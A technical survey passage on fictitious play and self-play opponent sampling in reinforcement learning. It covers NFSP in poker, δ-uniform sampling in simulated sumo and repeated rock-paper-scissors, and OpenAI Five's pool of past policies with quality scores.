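Visiting every state is impossible in a large game, so a practical method has to estimate both the best response and the average from sample hands, and both estimates will contain errors. Leslie and Collins (2006), in *Generalised weakened fictitious play*, established which errors do no lasting harm. They consider any process of the form

$$\sigma_{n+1} \in (1-\alpha_{n+1})\,\sigma_n + \alpha_{n+1}\bigl(b_{\epsilon_n}(\sigma_n) + M_{n+1}\bigr)$$

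Here $\sigma_n$ is the pair of average policies after round $n$, and $b_{\epsilon_n}(\sigma_n)$ is the set of replies that earn within $\epsilon_n$ of a best response. $M_{n+1}$ is the error made in adding the reply to the average. The process converges to the set of equilibria in every two-player zero-sum game under three conditions:

- The step sizes $\alpha_n$ go to zero, but their sum is infinite. If they stayed large, the average would never settle, and if they shrank too fast, it could stop before it reached an equilibrium.
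- The best-response gap $\epsilon_n$ goes to zero. It can do so at any speed.
- The errors $M_n$ cancel out. More precisely, take any later stretch of rounds whose step sizes add up to at most some fixed number $T$, and add up the errors in it, each multiplied by its step size. The largest such sum must go to zero as the starting round gets later.

The last condition allows noise but not consistent bias. If a player records the action taken in a sample hand instead of the probabilities it was drawn from, the errors average out to zero. Leslie and Collins note that such errors meet the condition with probability one if the step sizes shrink faster than $1/\log n$. A bias that always points the same way fails the condition, however small, because it moves the average by about $T$ times its own size over each such stretch.

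The proof compares the process with a continuous one in which the averages move steadily towards best responses. As the steps and errors shrink, the two paths become nearly identical. In a two-player zero-sum game, the continuous process can keep circulating only among equilibria, even with small shocks. The argument also covers potential games and most games in which one player has only two actions.

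The theorem also holds for step sizes that give recent policies more weight than old ones, such as $1/\sqrt{n}$. A constant step size does not meet the theorem's step-size condition, because the average would then always depend mainly on a fixed number of recent policies.

### Learning from sampled hands

*Fictitious self-play* is the sampled version of XFP that replaces both operations with machine learning. Once the opponent's policy is fixed, a two-player game becomes an ordinary learning problem for one player, with the opponent as part of the environment. Reinforcement learning can therefore find an approximate best response. Each player estimates its average policy by using supervised learning to imitate its own past behaviour.

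Imitation also weights the policies automatically. In the earlier example, the record of 1,000 hands contains 450 raises and 50 other actions at the decision. A player who counts them gets a raising probability of 0.9 without calculating how often each policy reaches the decision.

The opponent's average strategy changes every round, so the best response is always slightly out of date, but the agent doesn't have to relearn it from scratch. Heinrich and colleagues show that a reply within $\epsilon$ of a best response remains within $\epsilon + \alpha(R - \epsilon)$ after the averages take a step of size $\alpha$, where $R$ is the range of possible payoffs. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $R = 10$, a step of 1/100 can widen the gap to 0.199, but a step of 1/1,000 can widen it only to about 0.11. As the steps shrink, there is less to correct through reinforcement learning each round. Heinrich and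 colleagues expected a fixed amount of learning per round to be enough, but left the proof as an open question.

In their experiments, the program added three new hands per player in each round once its memory of 40,000 hands was full. It then replayed 30 hands to improve the best response. They gave this method and XFP 300 seconds each. (They add the two players' best-response winnings without halving the sum, so the exploitability figures below are half of theirs.)

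XFP clearly outperformed the sampled method in six-card Leduc but learned more slowly with a 60-card deck. XFP has to evaluate every pair of private cards, so its computation grows with the square of the number of cards, while the number of information states grows only linearly.

The gap was wider in River poker, the last betting round of Texas hold'em. The version tested has about 10 million states but only around 4,000 information states. In one test, an expert player supplied realistic beliefs about which cards each side would hold by that point. With a starting pot of 6, the sampled method reached an exploitability of 0.055 after 30 seconds, while XFP was still above 0.13 after 300. XFP spends as much time on implausible hands as on likely ones, while sampling concentrates on the hands that come up.

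### Neural fictitious self-play

Counting actions requires a separate entry for every information state, so what a player learns in one situation does not carry over to similar ones. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, replaced the tables with neural networks. In *neural fictitious self-play*, or NFSP, each player has two networks and two memories. The best-response network estimates $Q(s, a)$, the return the player can expect after taking action $a$ in information state $s$. The average network outputs a probability for each action. All players repeat the following steps while playing against each other:

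1. Before each hand, the agent chooses a policy for the whole hand. With probability $\eta$, usually 0.1, it uses the best-response network and takes the action with the highest estimated return, apart from occasional random exploration. Otherwise, it draws its actions from the average network.
2. It records every step of the hand in the first memory: the information state, the action, the reward and the next information state.
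3. If it is using the best-response network, it also copies the information state and the action into the second memory.
4. It trains the best-response network by Q-learning on samples from the first memory. For each sample, Q-learning moves $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \max_{a'} Q'(s', a')$, which is the reward plus the estimated value of the best next action. $Q'$ is an older copy of the network that the program refreshes from time to time, so that the target does not shift with every update.
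5. It trains the average network on samples from the second memory, raising the probability of the recorded actions by minimising $-\log \Pi(a \mid s)$.

The average network $\Pi$ is the final product, since fictitious play's guarantee applies to the average.

NFSP records the actions of its past policies instead of saving copies of their networks. It overwrites the best-response network throughout training, so all that remains of an old policy is a set of records of situations and the actions it took in them, scattered among millions of others. In most hands, the opponent is a single network trained to imitate the whole collection, which approximates drawing an opponent at random from all past best responses. This avoids storing and loading thousands of networks, but a developer cannot bring back a particular old policy, measure how well the agent does against it, or choose it more often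 because it is hard to beat.

Reservoir sampling lets the second memory represent all past best responses equally, even though it has room for only a small share of their actions. Once a memory with room for $K$ records is full, the program stores the $n$-th record with probability $K/n$, replacing a randomly chosen record. Every record so far then has the same chance, $K/n$, of being in the memory. If the memory holds 2 million records, the 20-millionth has a 10% chance of getting in. A memory that kept only the latest 2 million would contain just the recent policies, which amounts to averaging with a constant step size.

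The first memory keeps only recent hands because it should show how the opponent plays now. Hands from much earlier in training would show an outdated average.

**The anticipatory parameter.** Each agent plays its best response with probability $\eta = 0.1$ and its average policy otherwise, so that both memories receive useful data. If both agents always played their average policies, each could still learn a best response, because Q-learning can learn about one policy from data generated by another. But they would never play those best responses, so the second memory would stay empty. If they always played their best responses, neither would ever face the other's average policy.

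The mixture can also be read as a forecast. An opponent who plays best response $\beta$ a tenth of the time and its average policy $\pi$ otherwise plays $\pi + 0.1(\beta - \pi)$ overall, which is roughly where its average policy is heading. Shamma and Arslan showed in 2005 that responding to such a forecast can make a continuous version of fictitious play more stable, if $\eta$ suits the game. Anticipatory fictitious play, the later variant by Cloud and colleagues, uses a similar forecast.

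### Results in Leduc and limit Texas hold'em

Heinrich and Silver first tested NFSP on six-card Leduc. The first memory could hold 200,000 records and the second 2 million. The networks received only the cards and the betting history, encoded as 30 numbers, with no human judgement of hand strength. Exploitability fell to 0.06, a level XFP typically reaches after around 1,000 passes through the whole game. Larger networks did better than smaller ones.

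They then changed one component at a time:

| Change to NFSP | Result in Leduc |
|---|---|
| Second memory keeps only the most recent records | Training diverged |
| $\eta$ raised from 0.1 to 0.5 | Exploitability stopped improving early |
| Second memory favours recent records, but keeps some old ones | Noisy performance |

The first row is the best evidence in these experiments that old policies matter, because only the age of the records changed while the networks and learning rules stayed the same.

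The comparison with ordinary deep Q-learning supports the same conclusion. Apart from exploration, both agents always played their latest Q-learning policy, which is the same as setting $\eta = 1$. Heinrich and Silver tried 12 combinations of learning rate, exploration and memory type, and even the best produced a highly exploitable policy. This is unsurprising, because Q-learning picks one action in each situation, and a poker player who never varies their play reveals what they hold.

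A second network recorded the average of the Q-learning policies without influencing play, and this average did not approach equilibrium either. Recording the average was therefore not enough in Leduc, and the agents also had to train against it. Heinrich and Silver attribute part of the difference to the data. Q-learning agents that play only each other change their behaviour abruptly and visit a narrow range of situations, whereas NFSP's opponents change ever more slowly.

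Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues (2019), in *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent*, point out that NFSP needs a memory of 2 million records for Leduc, a game with only six cards. Their method, exploitability descent, keeps no records and adjusts each policy directly against an exact best response. It reached a similar level in Leduc after about 100,000 iterations, compared with about a million for NFSP. They caution that the two are not directly comparable, because NFSP has to learn its best responses from sample hands.

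Two-player limit Texas hold'em was a much harder test. Bowling and colleagues had essentially solved the game in 2015 with counterfactual regret minimisation, another method based on self-play. NFSP was still attractive because it used no hand-made groupings of similar cards, which other programs relied on to shrink the game. Its networks had four hidden layers, and its second memory held 30 million records. Heinrich and Silver tried nine configurations and played the best one against the top three programs from the 2014 Annual Computer Poker Competition.

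NFSP lost to all three, by 52 thousandths of a big blind per hand against escabeche, 17 against SmooCT and 14 against Hyperborean, each with an uncertainty of about 9. By comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 750, and expert humans win 40 to 60 in high-stakes online games. The losses to SmooCT and Hyperborean were therefore small, and NFSP's results were similar to those of the top half of the competition's programs.

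Win rates like these are weaker evidence of closeness to equilibrium than the exploitability measured in Leduc. The version that played the matches always took the average network's most probable action, so it lacked the randomness that makes an equilibrium policy hard to exploit. During training, this version lost about 20 thousandths per hand to SmooCT, while the average policy itself, which samples its actions, lost about 50. The more predictable policy did better, but SmooCT was not designed to exploit it.

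### Where the convergence proof stops applying

The theorem of Leslie and Collins covers XFP, but not NFSP. Each of its conditions becomes doubtful once neural networks do the learning.

The best-response gap has to shrink to zero. In NFSP, the best-response network gets a fixed number of training steps per game step while its opponent keeps changing, and nothing guarantees that it catches up. The network may also be too small to represent a best response. Heinrich and Silver imitated imperfect learning by adding random noise to XFP's best responses. More noise gave worse results, but exploitability kept falling at every noise level they tried. This suggests that XFP can tolerate random mistakes, but a network is more likely to make systematic ones because it treats similar-looking situations alike even when they call for different play.

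Systematic errors are an even bigger problem for the average. If the average network always bluffs slightly too often with a certain kind of hand, more training data of the same sort will not cancel the error. The theorem rules out this kind of bias.

Reservoir sampling approximates a step size of $1/t$, but in hold'em Heinrich and Silver never let the chance of accepting a new record fall below 25%. Their memory held 30 million records, so this limit took effect after 120 million had been generated, and from then on new records gradually replaced those of old policies at a constant rate. When they gave XFP a constant step size in Leduc, exploitability levelled off above zero instead of diverging. Smaller steps lowered the final exploitability but slowed early progress.

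Fixing $\eta$ at 0.1 causes another mismatch, because the agent learns a best response to a mixture that is only 90% average policy. Even an exact best response to that mixture can fall short of a best response to the average policy by up to $\eta/(1-\eta)$ times the payoff range, which is one-ninth of the range here. The original fictitious self-play algorithm could avoid this by lowering $\eta$ to $1/k$ in round $k$, which makes the mixture identical to the new average.

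NFSP can still succeed, as it did in Leduc, but its convergence is an experimental finding that needs to be checked in each new game. When Rudolph and colleagues retested NFSP in 2025, they found no advantage over simpler policy-gradient methods.

### Later versions and what they repaired

Most of the criticism has focused on the best-response network. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) found in *Monte Carlo Neural Fictitious Self-Play* that NFSP was slow even in tiny games. Ordinary fictitious play converged within 200 iterations in matching pennies, where each player picks heads or tails. NFSP needed more than 3,000 iterations in the same game and more than 10,000 in rock-paper-scissors. NFSP's exploitability kept oscillating on a 4×4 version of the board game Othello.

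They blamed Q-learning, which estimates the value of a move from its own estimate of the next position, so early errors feed into later ones. Their version instead finds the best response with Monte Carlo tree search. Before each move, the program simulates many continuations, guided by a network that suggests moves and evaluates positions. It then favours the moves the search tried most often. The network learns from the final results of games. The rest of NFSP stays the same, including the reservoir and $\eta = 0.1$. With this change, exploitability in small Othello approached zero.

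Othello has no hidden information, however, so this experiment doesn't show that the repair works in poker, where a player would have to guess the opponent's cards before searching ahead. Zhang and colleagues tested a different change in a simplified Leduc game, where they kept Q-learning but ran several copies of the game in parallel. After about two hours of training, exploitability was around 0.64, compared with 0.75 for ordinary NFSP. Both figures are far above the 0.06 that Heinrich and Silver reported for standard Leduc, so neither method was close to equilibrium.

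Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) address the best-response gap more directly in *Optimize Neural Fictitious Self-Play in Regret Minimization Thinking*. In NFSP, the gap can grow from one update to the next, even if it shrinks in the long run. They replace Q-learning with a form of regret matching, which favours actions in proportion to how much more they would have earned than the current policy. They argue theoretically that this drives the gap to zero, but they do not account for errors in the neural network that estimates the regrets.

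Chen and colleagues' version reached lower exploitability than NFSP in Leduc, in a small form of Liar's Dice and in tic-tac-toe. The NFSP baseline was poor at tic-tac-toe, losing 84% of its matches when moving second and 67% when moving first, although correct play never loses. The new method clearly beat this baseline, but a better-tuned NFSP might have narrowed the difference. The head-to-head results were much closer in Leduc, where they used Heinrich and Silver's settings. Over 40 million hands in each seat, the new method lost an average of 0.01 per hand when playing first and won 0.15 when playing second.

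All of these versions still need to play millions of new hands. *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2024) studies what can be learned from only a fixed set of recorded games. Ordinary reinforcement learning on such a set finds a good reply to the players who produced the records, but another opponent may easily exploit that reply. Fictitious play needs replies to a series of changing opponents who never appear in the data.

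Their solution is to give the records different weights. Suppose the recorded opponent raised in some situation with probability 0.2, and the current average policy would raise there with probability 0.6. If both are equally likely to get there, each record of that raise should count three times as much. In general, the weight is

$$w = \frac{x_{\pi}(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{x_{b}(s)\,\pi_b(a \mid s)}$$

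where $\pi$ is the opponent that the learner should face, $\pi_b$ is the opponent in the records, and $x_\pi$ and $x_b$ are the probabilities that their own earlier actions lead to $s$. After weighting, the old records resemble hands against the new opponent, and a standard offline learning method can compute a best response from them.

No weighting can make up for situations missing from the records. To illustrate this, Chen and colleagues added a second "rock" action to rock-paper-scissors, identical to the first. Their data contained a single example of it, in which it beat scissors. An offline learner without safeguards estimated that this action always wins and chose it every time, although paper beats it. A learner with a penalty for actions rare in the data came close to equilibrium. But the penalty can also do harm. In another dataset, the only recorded action for one player was a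 losing one, and a weaker penalty gave better results because it let the player try other actions.

On five Leduc datasets of 10,000 hands each, every variant of the method produced less exploitable policies than the existing offline methods tested. The datasets ranged from nearly complete coverage of the game to hands from only five different policies. For the narrower datasets, even an equilibrium of the recorded part of the game was highly exploitable in the full game.

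The offline version also changes how the average policy works. A network trained to imitate the records could choose only actions that appear in them. Chen and colleagues therefore keep every best response as a separate policy and draw one at random before each game. This takes more storage than a single average network but introduces no imitation error, because the random draw is the average policy by definition. Past policies are again stored as checkpoints, which the developer can replay and test one by one.

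## Uniform sampling from recent or all past policies: simulated wrestling and repeated rock-paper-scissors

The simplest way to use stored checkpoints is to draw one at random before each game and train the newest policy against it. This needs no second network to imitate the average policy and no estimate of which old policies are hard to beat. The main choice is how far back to sample. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) used this method to train simulated bodies to wrestle, race and take penalty kicks, and later studies often use the method as a baseline.

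### How far back to look

Suppose training has reached iteration $v$ and the program has saved a checkpoint after every iteration. Before each game, it draws the opponent's iteration number from

$$\text{Uniform}(\delta v,\; v)$$

where $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1. This is *δ-uniform self-play*. With $\delta = 0$, every checkpoint since the start of training is equally likely. With $\delta = 1$, only the newest is available, which is current-policy self-play. With $\delta = 0.7$ and 100 checkpoints, the program chooses among the newest 30.

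For values of $\delta$ in between, the window grows as training goes on, but every old policy eventually drops out of it. A policy saved at iteration 1,000 can still appear as an opponent until iteration 2,000 if $\delta = 0.5$, but only until iteration 1,250 if $\delta = 0.8$.

With $\delta = 0$, the learner faces the average policy of the pool, as in fictitious play, but the two methods differ in several ways:

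- Fictitious play adds a best response to the pool in each round. Here the learner takes a few gradient steps from its current parameters and the program saves the result, however well or badly it does against the pool. The theorem of Leslie and Collins tolerates imperfect responses only if their shortfall shrinks to zero, and nothing guarantees that here.
- Each policy starts from the one before it, so neighbouring checkpoints are nearly identical. A pool of a thousand may contain only a few distinct ways of playing.
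- The developer keeps the last policy instead of the average.

Researchers who use such pools generally acknowledge that their methods differ from exact fictitious play. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) gives the newest checkpoint extra weight and samples the rest uniformly. It describes its method as following the central principle of fictitious play without implementing it exactly.

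Bansal and colleagues first trained two ants (simulated four-legged bodies) to race, each against the newest version of the other. One agent pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. An agent that loses every game gets little information about which of its actions were good. When each agent trained against random old versions of its opponent instead, the two agents' rewards stayed closer together and training was more stable.

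### Simulated wrestling

To find out how far back to sample opponents, Bansal and colleagues trained agents for sumo, in which two agents try to knock each other down or push each other out of a round arena. They used four values of $\delta$ and two bodies, an ant with eight powered joints and a humanoid with 17. They trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy.

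The winner of a match gets 1,000 points and the loser gets −1,000, but both get −1,000 for a draw. The game is therefore not strictly zero-sum, so the convergence theorems for two-player zero-sum games would not cover it even if the learner found perfect best responses.

For each body, the four agents then played each other at equal amounts of training. The results are averaged over 30 points in training, spaced 100 iterations apart and starting after iteration 3,000. Each win rate comes from 800 matches. The table gives each agent's average results against the other three, and the remaining matches were draws.

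| Training opponents | Humanoid: won | Humanoid: lost | Ant: won | Ant: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest only ($\delta = 1$) | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Newest fifth ($\delta = 0.8$) | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Newest half ($\delta = 0.5$) | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| All history ($\delta = 0$) | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Training against only the newest opponent gave the lowest win rate for both bodies, but the best setting differed between them. For the humanoid, sampling from the newest half of the history was clearly best. That agent won 73% of its matches against the agent trained on all history and lost 16%. Using all history was worse than using the newest fifth and only modestly better than using no history, winning 55% of their direct matches and losing 37%. For the ant, using all history was best against every rival, and the other three settings performed almost the same.

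Bansal and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the quality of the oldest opponents. An untrained ant moves at random but stays on its feet, and in a small arena it is still a reasonable opponent. An untrained humanoid can't stand, so it loses within a few steps and the other agent learns almost nothing from the match. With $\delta = 0$, such matches become rare only slowly. At iteration 3,000, one match in six is still against a policy from the first 500 iterations, when the agents received extra rewards for basic skills such as staying upright.

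This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. A direct test would remove the humanoids that cannot stand and keep the rest of the pool. The evidence also comes from only one agent per setting and body. The many matches measure the strength of those agents precisely, but not how much a second training run would have changed the ranking.

Sampling from an agent's own history also did not prevent all overfitting. After very long training, Bansal and colleagues found policies that did well against their usual opponents but poorly against opponents from runs with a different random seed. So they trained three policies together and drew each opponent from the current and past versions of all three. The best humanoid policy trained this way did significantly better than the best of three trained separately, but joint training made little difference for the ant. The researchers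 suspect that separate ant runs produce similar behaviour, so combining them adds little variety.

### A growing pool gives early policies more games

In Hernandez and colleagues' framework, a "curator" decides after each game which policies enter and leave the pool (the "menagerie"). In $\delta$-uniform self-play, the curator keeps every copy, and $\delta$ affects only the sampling rule.

Every policy in the pool must derive from the policy being trained, so the framework excludes hand-written opponents. Ideally, the learner would train against all possible policies, but this is impossible in any sizeable game, so the pool serves as a small substitute. Hernandez and colleagues explicitly assume that a good enough substitute exists.

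The framework draws attention to a side effect of uniform sampling. An early policy is available for more games than a late one, so it appears more often over the whole run. Hernandez (2022), in *Opponent Awareness at all levels of the Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Stack*, gives a short proof. Suppose that in each episode the program adds one policy to the pool and then draws one opponent uniformly. In episode $k$ the pool holds $k$ policies, so each has a chance of $1/k$. After $n$ episodes, the expected number of games against the $i$-th policy is

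$$S_i = \sum_{k=i}^{n} \frac{1}{k}$$

The sum has more terms when $i$ is small. Over 500 episodes, the learner meets the first policy about 6.8 times, the 250th about 0.7 times and the last about 0.002 times. The first 50 policies account for a third of all games, and the first 250 for about 85%.

Hernandez and colleagues worry that so many games against early, often random, policies slow learning, and the humanoid results fit this concern. However, fictitious play has the same imbalance, so whether it is a defect depends on if the developer wants a strong policy soon or an average that converges.

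Their proposed correction, *δ-limit uniform* sampling, favours recent policies. Number the policies in a pool of size $M$ from 0 (the oldest) to $M-1$ (the newest). With $\delta = 0$, the probability of drawing policy $e$ is

$$p_e = \frac{1/(M-e)^2}{\sum_{j=0}^{M-1} 1/(M-j)^2}$$

The newest policy has weight 1, the one before it 1/4, the next 1/9, and so on. In a pool of 100 policies, the weights add up to about 1.635, so the newest policy gets $1/1.635$, or 61%, of the games. The table compares this with uniform sampling.

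| Sampling rule, pool of 100 | Newest policy | Ten newest | Oldest 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, all history ($\delta = 0$) | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Uniform, newest half ($\delta = 0.5$) | 2% | 20% | 0% |
| δ-limit uniform ($\delta = 0$) | 61% | 95% | 0.6% |

Growing the pool hardly changes the newest policy's share, which levels off at 61%. Under uniform sampling, it would keep shrinking towards zero.

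The correction evens out the totals. Over 500 episodes, the learner now meets the first policy about 1.5 times and the 250th about once. But nearly all of a policy's games come immediately after the program saves it, when it is still almost identical to the learner. By the time the learner might have forgotten how to beat an old policy, the program almost never samples it. Preventing forgetting depends on how often old policies appear late in training, so equal totals over a whole run are a poor target.

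### Which rules cycled in repeated rock-paper-scissors

Hernandez and colleagues compared the rules in a game of ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors. The player with the higher total wins, and a random draw settles ties. Each player sees only the last three rounds. The game is still highly cyclic, but repetition adds a little skill, because an agent can learn to exploit an opponent's habits.

They trained a PPO agent under each rule, saved 100 checkpoints, and played every checkpoint against every other from the same run. If training made steady progress, each checkpoint would beat all earlier ones and lose to all later ones.

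| Sampling rule | Results against the agent's own checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Newest only | Beat its immediate predecessor, then alternated between winning and losing against older checkpoints |
| δ-limit uniform ($\delta = 0$ or 0.5) | Cycled in much the same way |
| Uniform, newest half | Usually beat the newer half of its history, but lost to policies just outside the window |
| Uniform, all history | Beat most earlier checkpoints |
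| Nash-weighted pool | Mostly improved, but checkpoints after the 37th lost to the 20th–26th |

Given its weights, the failure of δ-limit sampling is to be expected. Hernandez and colleagues concluded that it overcorrects and behaves much like training against only the newest policy.

The newest-half result is the clearest evidence here that discarding old policies causes forgetting. Training penalises the learner for losing its ability to beat a policy only while that policy is in the window. The agent's win rates were also closer to 0% or 100% than under full history, which Hernandez and colleagues interpret as overfitting to a smaller set of opponents.

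These tables come from a single training run per rule. Hernandez and colleagues say the runs were representative of many, but publish no average or measure of variation. Each pair played only 30 games, so a recorded win rate near 50% could easily be off by ten percentage points or more. The broad bands of wins and losses are more reliable than any single entry.

The Nash-weighted pool is a simple case of policy-space response oracles, a family of methods that choose opponents by solving a game among the stored policies. The program treats the stored policies' win rates against each other as a payoff matrix, computes a Nash equilibrium, and draws opponents with the equilibrium probabilities. When the learner has won 72% of 50 games against these opponents, the program adds it to the pool.

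This admission test suits rock-paper-scissors badly. The initial policy probably plays almost at random, and no strategy can beat a perfectly random player more than half the time on average. Small changes to the test also greatly affected training. In runs of about 12,000 episodes with a 30-game test, a threshold of 60% admitted 332 policies, and training took more than two days, mostly spent computing equilibria. A threshold of 85% admitted no new policies, so the learner played only against the initial policy for the whole run. The modest result in the table may therefore reflect a poor choice of threshold more than a weakness of equilibrium weights.

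The second kind of evidence is a set of trajectory maps. Hernandez and colleagues recorded each training game as a list of both players' moves and plotted the games in two dimensions using t-SNE, a method that tries to place similar items near each other. For reference, they added 3,000 games in which an agent that always played the same move (rock, paper or scissors) faced a random opponent. These games formed three clusters. The researchers then divided 10,000 training games into 20 periods and drew arrows between the typical games of successive periods.

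Under uniform sampling from all history, the arrows passed through the clusters in order. The agent first played like the rock-only agent, then moved towards paper as rock-playing checkpoints built up in the pool. This resembles fictitious play worked out by hand, in which the best response changes only after enough of the history has changed. Under current-policy self-play and δ-limit sampling, the arrows jumped around the map with sharp turns. The patterns were similar whether or not the network had memory of earlier rounds.

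The full-history agent moved from one sign to another in the maps but did not cycle in the win-rate tables. Both results are possible because an agent can change style and still make progress if it can still beat its old styles. But the two studies also used different training settings and runs, and Hernandez and colleagues advise caution in comparing them.

### Beating old versions is not the same as being strong

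An agent's good record against its own past versions doesn't directly show how it would do against agents trained under other rules. To compare rules, Hernandez and colleagues took the checkpoints from two runs and asked what would happen if each side chose the best mixture of its own checkpoints. They repeated this comparison three times.

In repeated rock-paper-scissors, the differences between rules shrank towards zero as training went on. For part of the run, current-policy self-play even did better than full-history sampling and the Nash-weighted pool, although it clearly cycled. Hernandez and colleagues' explanation is that a learner that cycles quickly soon produces rock-like, paper-like and scissors-like checkpoints, and a mixture of those three is close to equilibrium. Cycling therefore matters less if the developer keeps the whole pool.

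Hernandez and colleagues repeated the study in Connect Four, where skill matters much more and cycling matters less. Full-history sampling again produced the steadiest improvement over past versions. In the equilibrium of the game among its 60 checkpoints, the last seven received 49% of the weight. Newest-half sampling again lost to policies that had recently dropped out of the window, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that Connect Four may be more cyclic than expected, or that the neural networks themselves introduce cycles.

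Yet sampling from the full history did not produce the strongest agents. Agents trained with the Nash-weighted pool beat those trained with every other rule, by an average of about 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1, and newest-half sampling and current-policy self-play came closest. The agents trained for only about 60,000 moves, which may be too short for a rule that pits them against weak early policies in many games. Both games are two-player and zero-sum, so the ranking may not carry over to larger groups or to cooperation.

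### Can the last policy settle down?

Longer training might not fix the problem of keeping only the last policy. Zhong, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization*, argue that three common rules for choosing an opponent (the newest policy, the best past policy or a random past policy) may fail to reach an equilibrium even in the simplest matrix games.

They demonstrate this directly for the newest policy. In matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, the two players' action probabilities circled the equilibrium without reaching it.

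The best-past rule keeps one champion and replaces it whenever a new policy beats it. In rock-paper-scissors, the champion can therefore change from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock forever.

Zhong and colleagues rely on theory to assess training against a random past policy. Fictitious play's guarantee covers the average policy, not the last one, which does not prove that the last policy will cycle. They did not test random-past sampling in their matrix games, and small gradient steps might behave better than fictitious play's sudden switches between pure actions.

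Their own method uses no past policies. It trains several pairs of agents at once, and each agent practises against the current opponent in the group that does best against it. The results against these hardest opponents give a lower estimate of exploitability, which each update tries to reduce. With four pairs, the agents' last policies came close to equilibrium in the matrix games. A convergence proof covers games whose payoff is convex in one player's parameters and concave in the other's, but neural network policies generally do not satisfy this condition.

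### Old opponents and the training budget

How well uniform sampling works also depends on how long training lasts. In a small grid-world version of football, Zhong and colleagues found that agents trained against random past policies improved the most slowly, which they attribute to the large share of games against weak opponents. In ant sumo, sampling from all history worked best, but the two studies trained on very different scales. Bansal and colleagues collected about 410,000 steps of experience in every iteration and ran thousands of iterations, while the football comparison covered roughly 32,000 games per agent.

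Zhong and colleagues' group-trained agents did better than agents trained with any of the three common rules in football, the board game Gomoku and ant sumo. But every agent played the same number of games, so training a group took more games in total. In sumo, training took about 2.4 hours with the common rules, but 10.8 hours for a group of four pairs and nearly 21 hours for eight pairs. The results do not show which method is best for a fixed amount of computing.

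Old opponents also did not help in short training runs on the card game Big 2. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* reports that, against the strongest rule-based test opponent, PPO had a win rate of 43.5% when trained with current-policy self-play and 40.6% when trained against earlier checkpoints. An even result in this four-player game would be 25%. A different learning algorithm showed a similar gap, 32.5% against 28.8%. Each figure comes from one training run. Part of the gap may also reflect the amount of data, because the learner controlled all four seats in current-policy self-play and learned from every one of them, while a game against frozen opponents provides fewer decisions to learn from.

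A badminton experiment suggests how the balance can change later in training. Ding (2026), in *ShuttleArena*, trained agents to play single rallies in a physics simulation, where they chose both their shots and where to move afterwards. For the first 3 million steps, training drew opponents mainly from a pool of six checkpoints, favoring the newest. It then split into two branches. One continued in the same way, while the other drew 70% of its opponents from a wider set of historical checkpoints, favoring recent ones less strongly, and most of the rest from checkpoints saved since the split.

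Across five training runs with different random seeds, the narrow branch stopped improving at about 3 million steps, while the wider one kept improving until about 5 or 6 million. Ratings came from matches against the same set of frozen opponents. Individual runs varied considerably, but the average difference was clear.

Ding's result fits the idea that recent opponents are efficient at first and that variety matters more once progress against them slows. It does not test uniform sampling, because even the wider rule favoured recent checkpoints. The branches also differed in their share of hand-written opponents, which rose from 5% to 10% and could account for part of the improvement.

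## Mostly the newest policy, sometimes an old one: Dota 2

A learner improves quickly by playing recent opponents, but it also needs games against old ones so that it doesn't forget how to beat them. Many projects therefore play most games against the newest policy and a minority against earlier ones, in proportions fixed in advance. The best-known example is OpenAI Five, which OpenAI trained from June 2018 to April 2019 to play Dota 2. In this video game, two teams of five heroes fight for about 45 minutes, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other's base. Each hero on OpenAI Five's team was controlled by a separate copy of the same neural network.

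OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its newest parameters and 20% against past versions. OpenAI included the past versions to prevent strategy collapse, the severe form of forgetting. Both shares stayed fixed as the pool of past versions grew.

### The pool and its quality scores

The program added a copy of the current policy to the pool every 10 iterations, or 320 gradient steps. In Rerun, a second training run that OpenAI started from scratch in May 2019, that meant a new copy about every 11 minutes. OpenAI kept every copy. The original run had passed 220,000 iterations by early April 2019, so its pool would have held about 22,000 policies.

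OpenAI changed the network, its inputs or the game version about every two weeks, and each time it had to convert every policy in the pool to the new format. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that if a conversion changed how the stored policies played, they would play worse from then on and the pool would become less useful.

Each stored policy $i$ has a quality score $q_i$, and the program draws opponents from the pool with probability

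$$p_i = \frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_j e^{q_j}}$$

Only the differences between scores matter. A policy whose score is 1 below another's gets about 37% as many games. A new policy starts with the highest score in the pool, so no other stored policy is more likely to be drawn. If the learner loses to a stored policy, no score changes. If it wins, the defeated policy's score falls:

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{\eta}{N p_i}$$

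Here $N$ is the number of policies in the pool, and $\eta$ is a learning rate fixed at 0.01.

Dividing by $p_i$ corrects for how often each policy plays. Without it, a frequently drawn policy would lose points faster than a rarely drawn one simply because it had more chances to lose. Suppose the learner beats policy $i$ with probability $w_i$. In each game against the pool, the program draws policy $i$ with probability $p_i$, so its score falls on average by

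$$p_i \cdot w_i \cdot \frac{\eta}{N p_i} = \frac{\eta\, w_i}{N}$$

The sampling probability cancels out, so the average rate of decline depends only on how often the learner wins.

The table shows the update for a pool of three policies.

| Stored policy | Score | Chance of being drawn | Drop in score after one defeat | Average drop per pool game if it always loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60% | 0.0056 | 0.0033 |
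| B | −0.69 | 30% | 0.0111 | 0.0033 |
| C | −1.79 | 10% | 0.0333 | 0.0033 |

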